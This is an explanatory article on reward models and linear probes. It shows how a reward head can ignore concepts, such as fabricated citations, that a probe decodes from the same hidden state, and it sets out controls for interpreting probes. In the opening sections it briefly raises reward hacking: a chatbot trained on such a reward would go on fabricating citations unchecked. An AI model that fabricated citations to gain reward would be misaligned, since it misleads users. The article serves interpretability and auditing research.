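# Concepts that linear probes find and reward heads ignore

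## How a reward model scores a response and how a probe reads it

A reward model is a neural network that gives text a numerical score meant to reflect human preference. Companies use these scores to train the language models behind chatbots. The reward model turns a response into a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and in the most common design a single linear layer, the reward head, computes the score from the final hidden state. Researchers can fit a small classifier, called a linear probe, to the same numbers to test whether they encode a concept, such as whether an answer is true. A probe can recover a concept that has little or no effect on the score. Similarly, a concept that a probe recovers from an ordinary language model's hidden states may have little or no effect on the text the model produces.

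Suppose an auditor collects 2,000 answers to medical questions. Half cite real papers and half cite papers that do not exist, but the two halves otherwise match. The auditor runs every answer through a reward model, saves the last hidden state each time, and fits a probe on most of the answers to detect fabricated citations. On the held-out answers, the probe ranks an answer with a fabricated citation above one with a real citation 99% of the time. Yet the average reward is 2.3 in both halves. Training a chatbot on this reward would not discourage fabricated citations, even though the vector from which the reward model computes its score contains the information needed to detect them.

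Parts of this case have real counterparts. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) fitted a linear probe to the hidden states of Tülu-3-8B, an open language model. The probe separated fabricated from real citations with an AUROC of 0.886 (explained below; guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect score is 1). Tülu-3-8B writes citations but does not score them, so the experiment provides no reward to compare with the probe's results. Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on four surface features of citations, including their number, but not on whether the cited work exists. On answers from a different model family, it preferred the finished chat model's answer to the raw pretrained model's in 86 percent of pairs, and the number of citations drove that preference. This preference model had no information about whether the citations were real, whereas the invented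 reward model has that information but does not use it in the score.

### From text to a hidden state

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a starting vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) examined two reward models. One of them, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

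Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The other part, a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on:

h (after the layer) = h (before the layer) + attention update + MLP update

Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. This view of the network goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). In a 32-layer model, the final vector is the starting vector plus 64 updates. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, even if no later computation needs it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes such material as leftovers from earlier processing that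 a probe can find but the rest of the network may never use.

Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector at the last token is the only one that the whole prompt and response can influence. This makes it the natural vector to score. From here on, h means this vector after the network's final rescaling step.

### From a hidden state to a score

A pretrained language model ends in a large matrix that turns h into one number for every token in its vocabulary, and those numbers give the probabilities of the next token. To make a reward model, developers remove that matrix and attach a linear layer with a single output:

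r = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h. The head multiplies each entry by its weight, adds up the products, and adds the constant b. OpenAI built the reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by removing the vocabulary layer in this way, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes. The method has hardly changed. *CRISP* (2026), which trains reward models to judge cultural propriety, attaches a randomly initialised linear head to the last real token of two Qwen3 models. The network also computes a vector at every other token, but *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that the standard design discards the outputs there.

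Developers differ in how much of the network they train. *CRISP* updates the head and all the layers below it, so training on preference data can change h. *OR Else* (2026) freezes a small Llama model and trains only the head, a network with one hidden layer and about a million parameters. Freezing the model leaves h as earlier training made it, so reward training changes only how the head uses h.

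The training data are comparisons. For InstructGPT, human labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI broke each ranking into pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. The Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of contests, connects such pairs to scores. It gives every item i a positive strength p_i and sets the probability that a judge prefers i to j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) carries out the next step: write each strength as e raised to the power of a score, p_i = exp(r_i), and the probability becomes

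P(i preferred to j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelers' actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

When both responses get the same score, the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. The loss drops to about 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and rises to about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores, adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the loss, the constant b cancels out, and a reward of 2.3 has no meaning by itself. OpenAI had to set the zero point separately for InstructGPT, shifting the rewards so that responses written by labelers averaged zero.

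This loss has no term for concepts such as truth or fabrication. They can affect the score only through labelers' choices and whatever correlates with them in the data. If labelers never look up the references, they can't tell a fabricated citation from a real one, so their choices don't directly train the reward model to score the fabricated one lower. The choices are also noisy; InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

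### From a score to a trained policy

The language model that developers train on the reward is called the policy. It writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The cycle repeats over many batches of prompts. For InstructGPT, the algorithm was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), and for each response y to a prompt x it maximised, leaving aside an optional extra term,

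r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to the response and π₀(y|x) is the probability that it had before this stage of training. The subtracted term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and β sets its strength.

The policy receives only the number r from the reward model, not the hidden state. In the invented case, the policy's training signal therefore contains nothing about fabrication on average, even if a probe could read fabrication cleanly from the hidden state.

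### Fitting and testing a linear probe

A linear probe for a yes-or-no concept computes

p = σ(v·h + c)

and p is its estimate of the probability that the concept is present. To fit it, a researcher runs labelled texts through the network, stores the hidden states, and adjusts v and c until p matches the labels as closely as possible. The network itself does not change. Apart from σ, which only squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, this is the same formula as the reward head's: a weighted sum of the entries of h plus a constant. The weights differ because the labels differ. The auditor's labels mark fabricated citations, while the head learned from human preferences, and nothing forces v and w to point the same way.

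A probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training examples, so only its performance on held-out data counts. How the data is split matters too. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for errors in the separate fields of a reference, such as author, title and year. They kept all references on the same topic together in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise the probe could have scored well by recognising topics. Naboulsi split the 4,587 citations by question for the same reason, putting about half in the test set. Naboulsi represented each citation by the average of the hidden states over its tokens at layer 14.

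Accuracy, the share of test cases that the probe gets right, is the simplest measure, but it misleads when one class is much larger than the other. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a run with written-out reasoning into a run without it will rescue the answer. For a Llama model, this works for only 17 percent of states, so a probe that always answered no would be 83 percent accurate without identifying any of the states that work.

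AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids the problem. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Whatever the balance of the classes, a probe that always answers "no" gets 0.5, the same as random guessing, and a perfect ranking gets 1.

The invented 0.99 is high for citations but plausible. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports at least 0.998 on simple true and false statements that differ only in the answer, such as naming Paris or Berlin as the capital of France. Citations that models produced themselves are harder, and Chen and colleagues got between 0.81 and 0.92 on them, depending on the field.

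Probes also work on reward models. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained linear classifiers on the final hidden states of several frozen reward models to detect six qualities, including harmlessness and correctness. For one 8-billion-parameter reward model, the harmlessness classifier was right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with 80.4 percent for an instruction-tuned Llama model of the same size with no reward training. For correctness, the accuracies were 72.6 and 69.4 percent. Much of what a probe finds in a reward model was probably there before the reward head was attached. Some of the accuracies should be read cautiously, though. On complexity, five different reward models of between 2 and 8 billion parameters all scored exactly 90.9 percent, as would be expected if about 91 percent of the test answers had the same label and the classifiers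 mostly guessed it.

### Decodable, used, and three separate claims

A concept is decodable from a hidden state if a probe of a stated kind can recover it. The model uses the concept if changing or removing it inside the model changes the output, which for a reward model is the score. Naboulsi concludes only that a signal correlated with fabrication is linearly decodable in Tülu-3-8B, not that the model knows a citation is fake.

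For reward models, it helps to distinguish further between senses of "used", because the head is only the last step of a long computation. This gives three claims, each with its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | The invented case |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is recoverable from a layer | A probe that succeeds on held-out data | True of the last layer, with an AUROC of 0.99 |
| The reward head responds to the concept | A difference in average score between responses with and without it | False, since both averages are 2.3 |
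| The model as a whole depends on the concept | A change in score when someone alters or removes the concept inside the running model | Unknown, since the auditor never intervened |

A reward model can depend on whether citations are fabricated even if answers with real and fake citations get the same average score. A middle layer might represent that a citation is fake, and later layers might then lower the score of confident answers and raise the score of cautious ones by the same amount. The averages would match, but removing the concept at that middle layer would shift almost every individual score. Different averages don't prove that the model depends on fabrication either. If answers with fabricated citations were also longer, and the model rewarded length, the averages would differ even if no part of the network computed anything from whether the papers exist.

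Nadaf's work shows why measuring what the reward depends on requires an intervention. Because h is a sum, the reward splits exactly into one contribution from each attention and MLP update. But replacing one update changes the input to later layers, which may compensate. In both reward models that Nadaf tested, the size of a component's contribution was a poor guide to what happened when its activity changed.

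Some published work treats evidence that a hidden state encodes a quality as evidence that the reward relies on it. Besides training classifiers, Huo and colleagues try to identify which qualities a reward model relies on when it scores a particular response. They cluster the hidden states of labelled examples and measure the distance from the new response's hidden state h to the centre of each cluster. They take a short distance to a harmlessness cluster as a sign that the reward relies more on harmlessness. The distances do seem useful for gauging confidence in the reward. Using them this way raised the trained policy's win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, by 5.2 percentage points. But the distances depend only on h and the cluster centres, so changing the reward head's weights w would change the rewards without changing the distances or the reliance inferred from them.

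## What a linear reward head responds to

A linear reward head reduces the hidden state h to a single number, r = w·h + b. If h moves by a vector δ, the score changes by w·δ. When δ is orthogonal to w (w·δ = 0), the score stays the same however long δ is. In a model whose hidden states have 4,096 entries, the directions orthogonal to w form a space of 4,095 dimensions. Two responses can differ in all of them and still earn the same reward, while a probe can use any of those dimensions.

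### The reward gap

Write μ₁ for the average hidden state over responses with a concept and μ₀ for the average over responses without it. Because the head is linear, the average of the scores equals the score of the average hidden state:

average reward with the concept = w·μ₁ + b

average reward without the concept = w·μ₀ + b

reward gap = w·(μ₁ − μ₀) = w·Δμ

The constant b cancels, and the result holds for any distribution of hidden states. In the hypothetical medical example, answers with fabricated citations and answers with real ones both have an average reward of 2.3, so w·Δμ = 0. The difference Δμ between their mean hidden states may be large, but it is orthogonal to w.

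A gap can also be small because the concept moves h only slightly. A probe can still detect the concept if the shift is large relative to the spread within each group. Suppose fabrication shifts one entry of h by 0.02, and that entry otherwise varies with a standard deviation of 0.002. The two groups then lie ten standard deviations apart, and a probe separates them almost perfectly. But the reward gap depends on the absolute distance along w, so if the head's weight on that entry is 1, the shift changes the score by only 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 0.02 predicts that labelers prefer the higher-scoring answer 50.5 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for a difference of 2.

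A linear probe can find concepts that a linear head ignores, but the reverse doesn't happen. If w·Δμ is not zero, then Δμ is not zero either, so a linear probe with enough training data can detect at least a trace of the concept. A nonlinear head, however, can use information that a linear probe misses. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer with an MLP output layer to do division modulo 97. The MLP got about 95 percent of held-out problems right, while a linear probe on the same hidden states got about 20 percent. With some random seeds, the network arranged the numbers in a circular pattern, and the linear probe succeeded in those runs and no others.

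### One term per component

Because h is a running sum of updates, the score splits into one term for the token's starting vector and one for each attention or MLP update:

r = w·(starting vector) + w·(attention update 1) + w·(MLP update 1) + … + b

A 32-layer model has 65 such terms plus b. The network rescales the running sum just before the head, which divides every term by the same number for any one text, so the terms still add up exactly. Nadaf built a software library based on this split. On a helpfulness comparison in Skywork, the last three MLPs had the largest terms, at 0.91, 1.90 and 5.60 reward points in layer order.

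The reward gap splits in the same way. Each component's share is the average of its term over responses with the concept minus the average over responses without it. Large shares may therefore cancel and leave a total of zero. For example, one attention block might add 1.2 points to answers with fabricated citations and a later MLP might subtract 1.2. The average rewards with and without fabricated citations would then match, as they do when all 65 shares are zero.

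A sparse autoencoder allows a finer split by writing h as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, each with a direction d and a strength f. Each feature contributes f × (w·d) to the score, so w·d is the number of reward points per unit of f. The split is approximate because the autoencoder leaves part of h unexplained.

### Why probe weights point somewhere else

A cosine near 0 between a probe's weights v and the head's weights w is not good evidence that the head ignores the concept. The cosine, the usual measure for comparing the two directions, is v·w divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size, so a value near 0 can make the probe and the head look unrelated. An example with two coordinates shows why this can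 mislead.

Let the hidden state be

h = (z + n, n)

where z is +1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and n is noise with mean zero that has nothing to do with z. The probe (1, −1) subtracts the second entry from the first and recovers z without error. The second entry contains no information about the concept. The probe gives it as much weight as the first because subtracting it cancels the noise.

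The average hidden state is (1, 0) with the concept and (−1, 0) without it, so Δμ = (2, 0). Three possible reward heads compare as follows.

| Head w | Score | Cosine with the probe (1, −1) | Cosine with Δμ | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | z + 2n | 0 | 0.71 | 2 |
| (0, −1) | −n | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | z | 1 | 0.71 | 2 |

The head (1, 1) is orthogonal to the perfect probe (1, −1), yet it rewards the concept as much as a head that copies the probe. The head (0, −1) has a cosine of 0.71 with the probe but responds only to noise. This head and the probe overlap only in the second coordinate, which the probe uses only to cancel n. For the same reason, removing the probe's direction from h does not fully erase z.

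Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give an example from brain imaging in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. One sensor records a brain signal mixed with a heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier weights both sensors equally, so a surgeon who read its weights as a map of the signal's source might cut in the wrong place. Haufe and colleagues call the classifier's weights a filter and the direction in which the signal shows up in the data a pattern. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the term "suppressor variables" for inputs like the second sensor, which help a classifier only by cancelling noise.

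A suppressor can get a larger weight than the informative entry. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes have averages (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the noise in the two entries is negatively correlated. The first entry alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and the second has almost none (0.04). The best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92 with weights proportional to (1, 2), giving the second entry twice the weight of the first. A reward head with weights (0, 1) would have a cosine of 0.89 with this classifier and a reward gap of zero.

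The general relation uses the covariance matrix Σ of the hidden states, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. For a probe fitted by least squares,

v is proportional to Σ⁻¹Δμ, and therefore Σv is proportional to Δμ

In the two-coordinate example, with noise variance s² and the concept present half the time, Σ has rows (1 + s², s²) and (s², s²). Multiplying it by the probe (1, −1) gives (1, 0), the direction of the mean difference. The factor Σ⁻¹ turns the probe away from directions in which h varies for other reasons. Filter and pattern agree for every concept only if h varies equally in all directions, and the hidden states of real networks don't vary that way.

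The relation also shows that an auditor should compute the covariance between the probe's output v·h and the reward over many texts, instead of the cosine between their weight vectors. This covariance is v·Σw, which for the least-squares probe equals w·Δμ up to a constant factor. In the example, it is 1 for the head (1, 1) and 0 for the head (0, −1), in line with their reward gaps.

### How far apart the two directions are in practice

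*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compares the weights and patterns of 150 probes, covering 25 tasks and three layers in each of two language models. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The pattern and the mean difference were nearly the same vector, with a median cosine of 0.99. Probe weights also varied more with the training data than the mean difference did. Each probe had five versions, trained on different subsets of the questions. For the two least similar versions, the median cosine was 0.82 (Llama) or 0.84 (Qwen) between weights and 0.99 between mean differences.

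An auditor could be badly wrong when the probe v and the mean difference Δμ have a cosine of 0.30, because a head orthogonal to either one could still have a cosine of 0.95 with the other. The comparison also depends on how the auditor fits the probe, because a strong penalty on large weights pulls v toward Δμ.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tested which of the two directions matters when training an output layer. They made 2,066 training images in which every waterbird appears over water and every landbird over land, so a classifier can classify them all correctly from the background alone. They used a fixed image model to turn each image into a vector, then trained an output layer on these vectors with an added penalty for responding to one chosen direction. The test images showed each type of bird on both backgrounds,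 and they measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations.

A linear output layer scored above 95 percent on the worst combination with the penalty along the mean difference between water and land backgrounds, but about 61 percent with the penalty along the least-squares probe direction. According to Fel and colleagues, the probe picks out directions in which the vectors vary little, so penalizing its direction still lets the output layer use background information from directions with more variation. A linear layer's average response to the concept disappears only when w·Δμ is zero, and setting w·v to zero still allows w·Δμ to take any value.

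The mean difference includes everything that differs on average between the two groups, not only the concept of interest. Fel and colleagues estimated theirs from 64 birds, each pasted onto both kinds of background, so that only the background changed. For citations, the equivalent is to write each answer twice, once with a real reference and once with a fabricated one of the same length and style. Otherwise part of w·Δμ may be reward for length or style.

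### Normalisation lets an orthogonal direction matter

Parts of the vector orthogonal to w can still affect the reward, because the rescaling step before the head divides by a number that depends on the whole vector. LayerNorm, a common version of this step, subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned gain and offset to each entry. RMSNorm, used in Llama models, skips the subtraction. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers can fold everything except the division into neighbouring weights.

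In a simple version that scales every vector to length 1, with w = (1, 0) and b = 0, the vector (3, 4) has length 5 and scores 3/5 = 0.60. Adding 4 to the second entry, which has zero weight, gives (3, 8), which has length 8.54 and scores 0.35. If the first entry had been −3, the same change would have raised the score from −0.60 to −0.35. Lengthening the vector in a direction orthogonal to w moves scores toward b from both sides, so it can shrink the difference between the scores of a good and a bad answer without changing which one scores higher.

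The formula w·Δμ remains exact as long as the auditor measures Δμ after the division. The two vectors are then (0.60, 0.80) and (0.35, 0.94), and their difference is not orthogonal to w. Before the division, the difference is (0, 4), which is orthogonal to w, so an auditor who used it would wrongly conclude that the head does not respond to the concept.

Language models do use this route. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies neurons in the last MLP that have unusually large output weights but almost no direct effect on next-token scores. In GPT-2 Small, the output matrix turns a vector of 768 entries into 50,257 token scores, and roughly a dozen of the 768 directions barely affect any score. These neurons write almost entirely into those directions.

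Stolfo and colleagues tested what the neurons were doing there by replacing each neuron's activity with its average value and measuring how much the model's prediction error changed over 25,600 tokens. They did this once with the LayerNorm divisor free to change and once with it fixed. The two measurements did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons but differed substantially for six of the unusual ones, and in some cases most of the effect disappeared when the divisor was fixed. By lengthening the vector, the neurons shrink all the token scores together, which makes the model less confident but rarely changes its first choice. The same kind of neuron appears in several other model families, including Llama 2 7B.

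The divisor can also carry more specific information. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 tiny transformers on sequences in which a hidden cause makes certain tokens likely to appear together. The trained networks used the final LayerNorm to track how many of the related variables had already appeared.

The effect of all this on a full-size model's performance is less clear. Baroni and colleagues replaced the division in GPT-2 models with a fixed scale, one block at a time, and retrained briefly after each replacement. The confidence neurons became inactive, but for the largest model, GPT-2 XL, the prediction loss rose by only about 0.03. The division mattered much more when they split the score into components. In the original GPT-2 Small, they compared each attention head's term, computed with the divisor held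 fixed, with the change in token scores when they subtracted that head's output and let the divisor adjust. On average the two differed by 49 percent of the size of the true change. Without the division, they matched exactly. The terms add up to the score in either case, but with the division in place, an auditor cannot tell from a term how much the score would change if the component were removed.

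A reward head gives no weight to 4,095 directions, compared with about a dozen for a language model's output matrix, so it leaves far more room for such effects. A reward model built from a pretrained language model may also inherit its confidence neurons, but experiments on language models cannot show whether they remain useful after reward training.

### A concept may have done its work earlier

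Suppose layer 10 adds 1 to the second entry of the running sum whenever a citation is fabricated. At layer 20, an MLP reads that entry and subtracts 1.5 from the first entry. No later layer cancels the 1, so it remains in the final sum. The head is w = (1, 0), and we ignore normalisation.

The head gives no weight to the second entry, but fabrication still lowers the reward by 1.5 points, because Δμ = (−1.5, 1) and w·Δμ = −1.5. If many other qualities also affect the first entry, it will be noisy, and a probe for fabrication will put nearly all its weight on the clean second entry. The probe's cosine with w will then be close to zero. An auditor would be wrong to conclude from this that the reward model ignores fabrication, because layer 20 has already used the leftover signal that the probe found and the head ignores.

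The split by component is misleading here too. Layer 20 gets a term of −1.5 and layer 10 gets zero, although layer 20 would have subtracted nothing without layer 10. Setting the second entry to zero at layer 15 raises the score of every answer with a fabricated citation by 1.5 points, while doing so just before the head changes no score.

### Averages can cancel

The reward gap is an average over all the texts in the sample, so opposite effects on confident and cautious answers can cancel. When each kind of answer is equally common with and without the concept, the overall gap is simply the weighted average of the gaps within each kind:

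w·Δμ = p₁(w·Δμ₁) + p₂(w·Δμ₂) + …

Here p₁ is the share of answers of the first kind and Δμ₁ is the mean difference among those answers. If a concept moved h by the same vector in every context, the mean differences would all be equal and could not cancel. Opposite effects arise only when the layers below the head combine the concept with its context, which large networks can easily do.

Paired answers help to catch effects that cancel out on average. The auditor scores each answer with a real citation and with a fabricated one, and looks at both the average and the spread of the differences. If fabrication lowers the scores of confident answers by 2 points and raises those of cautious answers by 2 points, and the two kinds are equally common, the average difference is 0 and the standard deviation is 2. Any change of wording moves the score a little and creates some spread, so the auditor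 also needs pairs in which one real citation replaces another for comparison.

An experiment on language models shows that averaging can completely remove an effect. For each question, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* builds a direction by contrasting copied hidden states that correct the model's answer with those that do not. When Llama answered without written reasoning, turning its last hidden state toward the question's own direction raised average accuracy from 46 to 85 percent. Turning it toward the average of these directions over a whole task left accuracy at 46 percent. Building the directions required knowing the right answers, so each may partly encode the answer to its own question, and averaging would cancel that content.

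### Heads with several objectives

Some reward models have more than one weight vector. ArmoRM, the other model that Nadaf examined, first computes 19 scores for separate objectives, each with its own weights w₁ to w₁₉. A second network, called a gate, reads the prompt x and produces 19 non-fixed mixing weights g₁(x) to g₁₉(x) that sum to one. Apart from a correction that ArmoRM applies to reduce bias, the reward is

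r = g₁(x)(w₁·h) + … + g₁₉(x)(w₁₉·h) = w(x)·h, where w(x) = g₁(x)w₁ + … + g₁₉(x)w₁₉

For two responses to the same prompt, the gate mixes the 19 vectors in the same way, so the head is still linear and the difference in reward is w(x) times the difference in their hidden states. Across prompts w(x) can vary, so the reward gap is no longer one fixed vector times Δμ. A change in h that is orthogonal to all 19 vectors does not affect the reward for any prompt, and such changes span at least 4,077 of the 4,096 dimensions.

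Effects can also cancel across prompts because the gate weights the objectives differently for each prompt. Suppose a head has only two objectives, helpfulness and safety, and a concept adds 1 to the helpfulness score and subtracts 1 from the safety score. If the gate assigns them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the reward changes by +0.8. If those weights are reversed, it changes by −0.8. The plain average of the two objectives' weight vectors shows no response. Nadaf's library uses such an average of ArmoRM's 19 vectors by default, though it also offers the separate vectors for closer analysis. A concept can therefore align weakly with the default direction and still produce strong responses on particular prompts.

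For a head with a hidden layer, like the one in *OR Else*, the gradient of the score with respect to h takes the place of w. This gradient can differ between two responses to the same prompt, and it predicts the effect of only small changes in h.

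## What high probe accuracy does and does not show

A probe can recover a concept with 99 percent accuracy even when the network does little to encode it. The probe may have learned the task from its training labels, using hidden states that supply little more than the identity of the words. Even if the network does encode the concept, it may not use the concept. Researchers have good controls for probes that learn the task themselves, but these controls cannot show whether the network uses what the probe finds.

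### Random labels as a control

Part-of-speech tagging means labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. A hidden state usually reveals which word it belongs to, so a probe with enough parameters can memorise that "dog" is a noun and "the" is an article, and so on for thousands of words. It would score well even if the network had computed nothing about grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much a probe can achieve in this way:

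1. Take the data and the set of labels from the real task, here 45 tags and about 40,000 training sentences.
2. Draw one tag at random for each distinct word in the vocabulary.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the context.
4. Train a new probe of the same kind on the same hidden states to predict the random tags, and test it on held-out sentences.
5. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

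In the control task, each word keeps the same random tag wherever it appears, so a probe can succeed by identifying the word and applying its memorised tag. If each occurrence got a new random tag, no probe could beat guessing on held-out sentences, and the control would not measure memorisation. The network cannot have learned the tags, because they didn't exist when it was trained.

Hewitt and Liang applied this to ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two main layers. The table gives accuracies in percent.

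| Hidden states | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, first layer | Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

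On ELMo's first layer, the larger neural network probe beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. Its high accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. Reducing it to 10 hidden units barely lowers its accuracy on the real tags and makes it much more selective. Dropout, the usual way to regularize such probes, did not make it more selective.

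Simple probes can miss information, though. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. A neural network got 92.3 percent right and a simpler probe got 89.0 percent, so some of this information may be available only to a nonlinear probe. But the neural network got 93.0 percent on the random version of the task, so its selectivity was negative.

An auditor who probes whole answers needs a different control from one that assigns a random label to each word. To test a probe for fabricated citations, the auditor could give each journal a random label and apply it to every answer that cites that journal. If a probe can learn these labels almost as well as it learns fabrication, its accuracy on fabrication might come from memorising which journals appear more often in the fabricated half of the data.

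### What the control score measures

A linear probe predicts parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but this may not mean that the first layer represents them better. The first layer is closer to the input, so a probe can identify the word more easily there. Word identity is a strong clue to the part of speech, so the first layer's small lead may come from memorised words. The probe does 6 points worse on random tags with the second layer than with the first, but only 0.6 points worse on real tags, so it must get more of its second-layer accuracy from something other than word identity.

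The untrained network in the table illustrates the same point. It combines ELMo's word vectors using random weights, so it has learned nothing from context, yet a linear probe scores 96.3 percent on it. Training the second layer appears to add only 0.3 points when measured by accuracy, but 10.8 when measured by selectivity.

This explanation assumes that the control score depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe. That dependence makes selectivity harder to interpret, as Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found in *Probing via Prompting*. They trained a short sequence of vectors, placed it in front of the input, and let GPT-2 itself produce the label, instead of training a classifier on its hidden states. They compared this prompting probe with two ordinary probes, on both the trained GPT-2 and a copy with random weights.

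| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Real tags, random weights | Random tags, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Neural network | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three, which suggests that it does the most learning of its own. But on the copy with random weights, prompting barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.6 percent), while the other two probes learn a good deal, which suggests the opposite. All three also do worse on random tags when the network's weights are random, so the control score depends on the network as well as the probe's capacity to memorise. Selectivity is therefore more useful for comparing similar probes on the same hidden states than for comparing different kinds of probe.

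Resetting the weights to random values is a useful control, and it gives a clear result for truth. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe to separate true from false statements about animals. All four reached an AUROC of 1.0 on Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.50 to 0.58 on the same architecture with random weights. Probes on an untrained network do well on parts of speech because the word itself nearly determines the answer, but whether a statement is true depends on facts the network hasn't learned.

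A probe that passes this test may still detect something narrower than truth. Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain statements and tested them on the negated versions. The probes did no better than chance on any of six topics for Llama-2-7B, but beat chance on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

### How much information, and for which reader

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a good probe should be weak. They treat probing as an attempt to estimate mutual information, the number of bits by which the hidden state R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

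I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the hidden state, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average loss can't be lower than H(T | R), so H(T) minus the loss is a lower bound on the information the hidden state carries about the label. The most accurate probe gives the tightest bound. On this view, choosing a less accurate probe because it is more selective only makes the estimate worse.

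Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task itself. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so a lookup table solves the task for every word it has seen. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, although learning a language involves a lot of memorising.

Their alternative is to keep the real labels and simplify the representation. They compared multilingual BERT, a language model that represents each word in its context, with fastText, which gives a word the same vector everywhere. English tags start with 3.61 bits of uncertainty. Probes on BERT left 0.23 bits and probes on fastText left 0.39, so context removed only another 0.16 bits. BERT did better in only five of eleven languages. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that changing the labels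 and changing the representations are equivalent if the control is random, so the choice between the two kinds of control may matter less than the dispute suggests.

The argument from mutual information undermines probing altogether if followed to its conclusion. Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same hidden states, so the hidden states contain all the information in the sentence. An unlimited probe could recover the text of a citation and look the paper up in a memorised library catalogue. It would detect fabrications perfectly from almost any network, including an untrained one. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and conclude that researchers would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network. They recommend studying how easily a probe can extract information, but do not define ease of extraction.

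Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a definition that fits. They start from a class V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and define the usable information that X carries about Y as

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can achieve without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest with X. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference between the two is ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, the same hidden state can hold a lot of information for one class of predictors and none for another.

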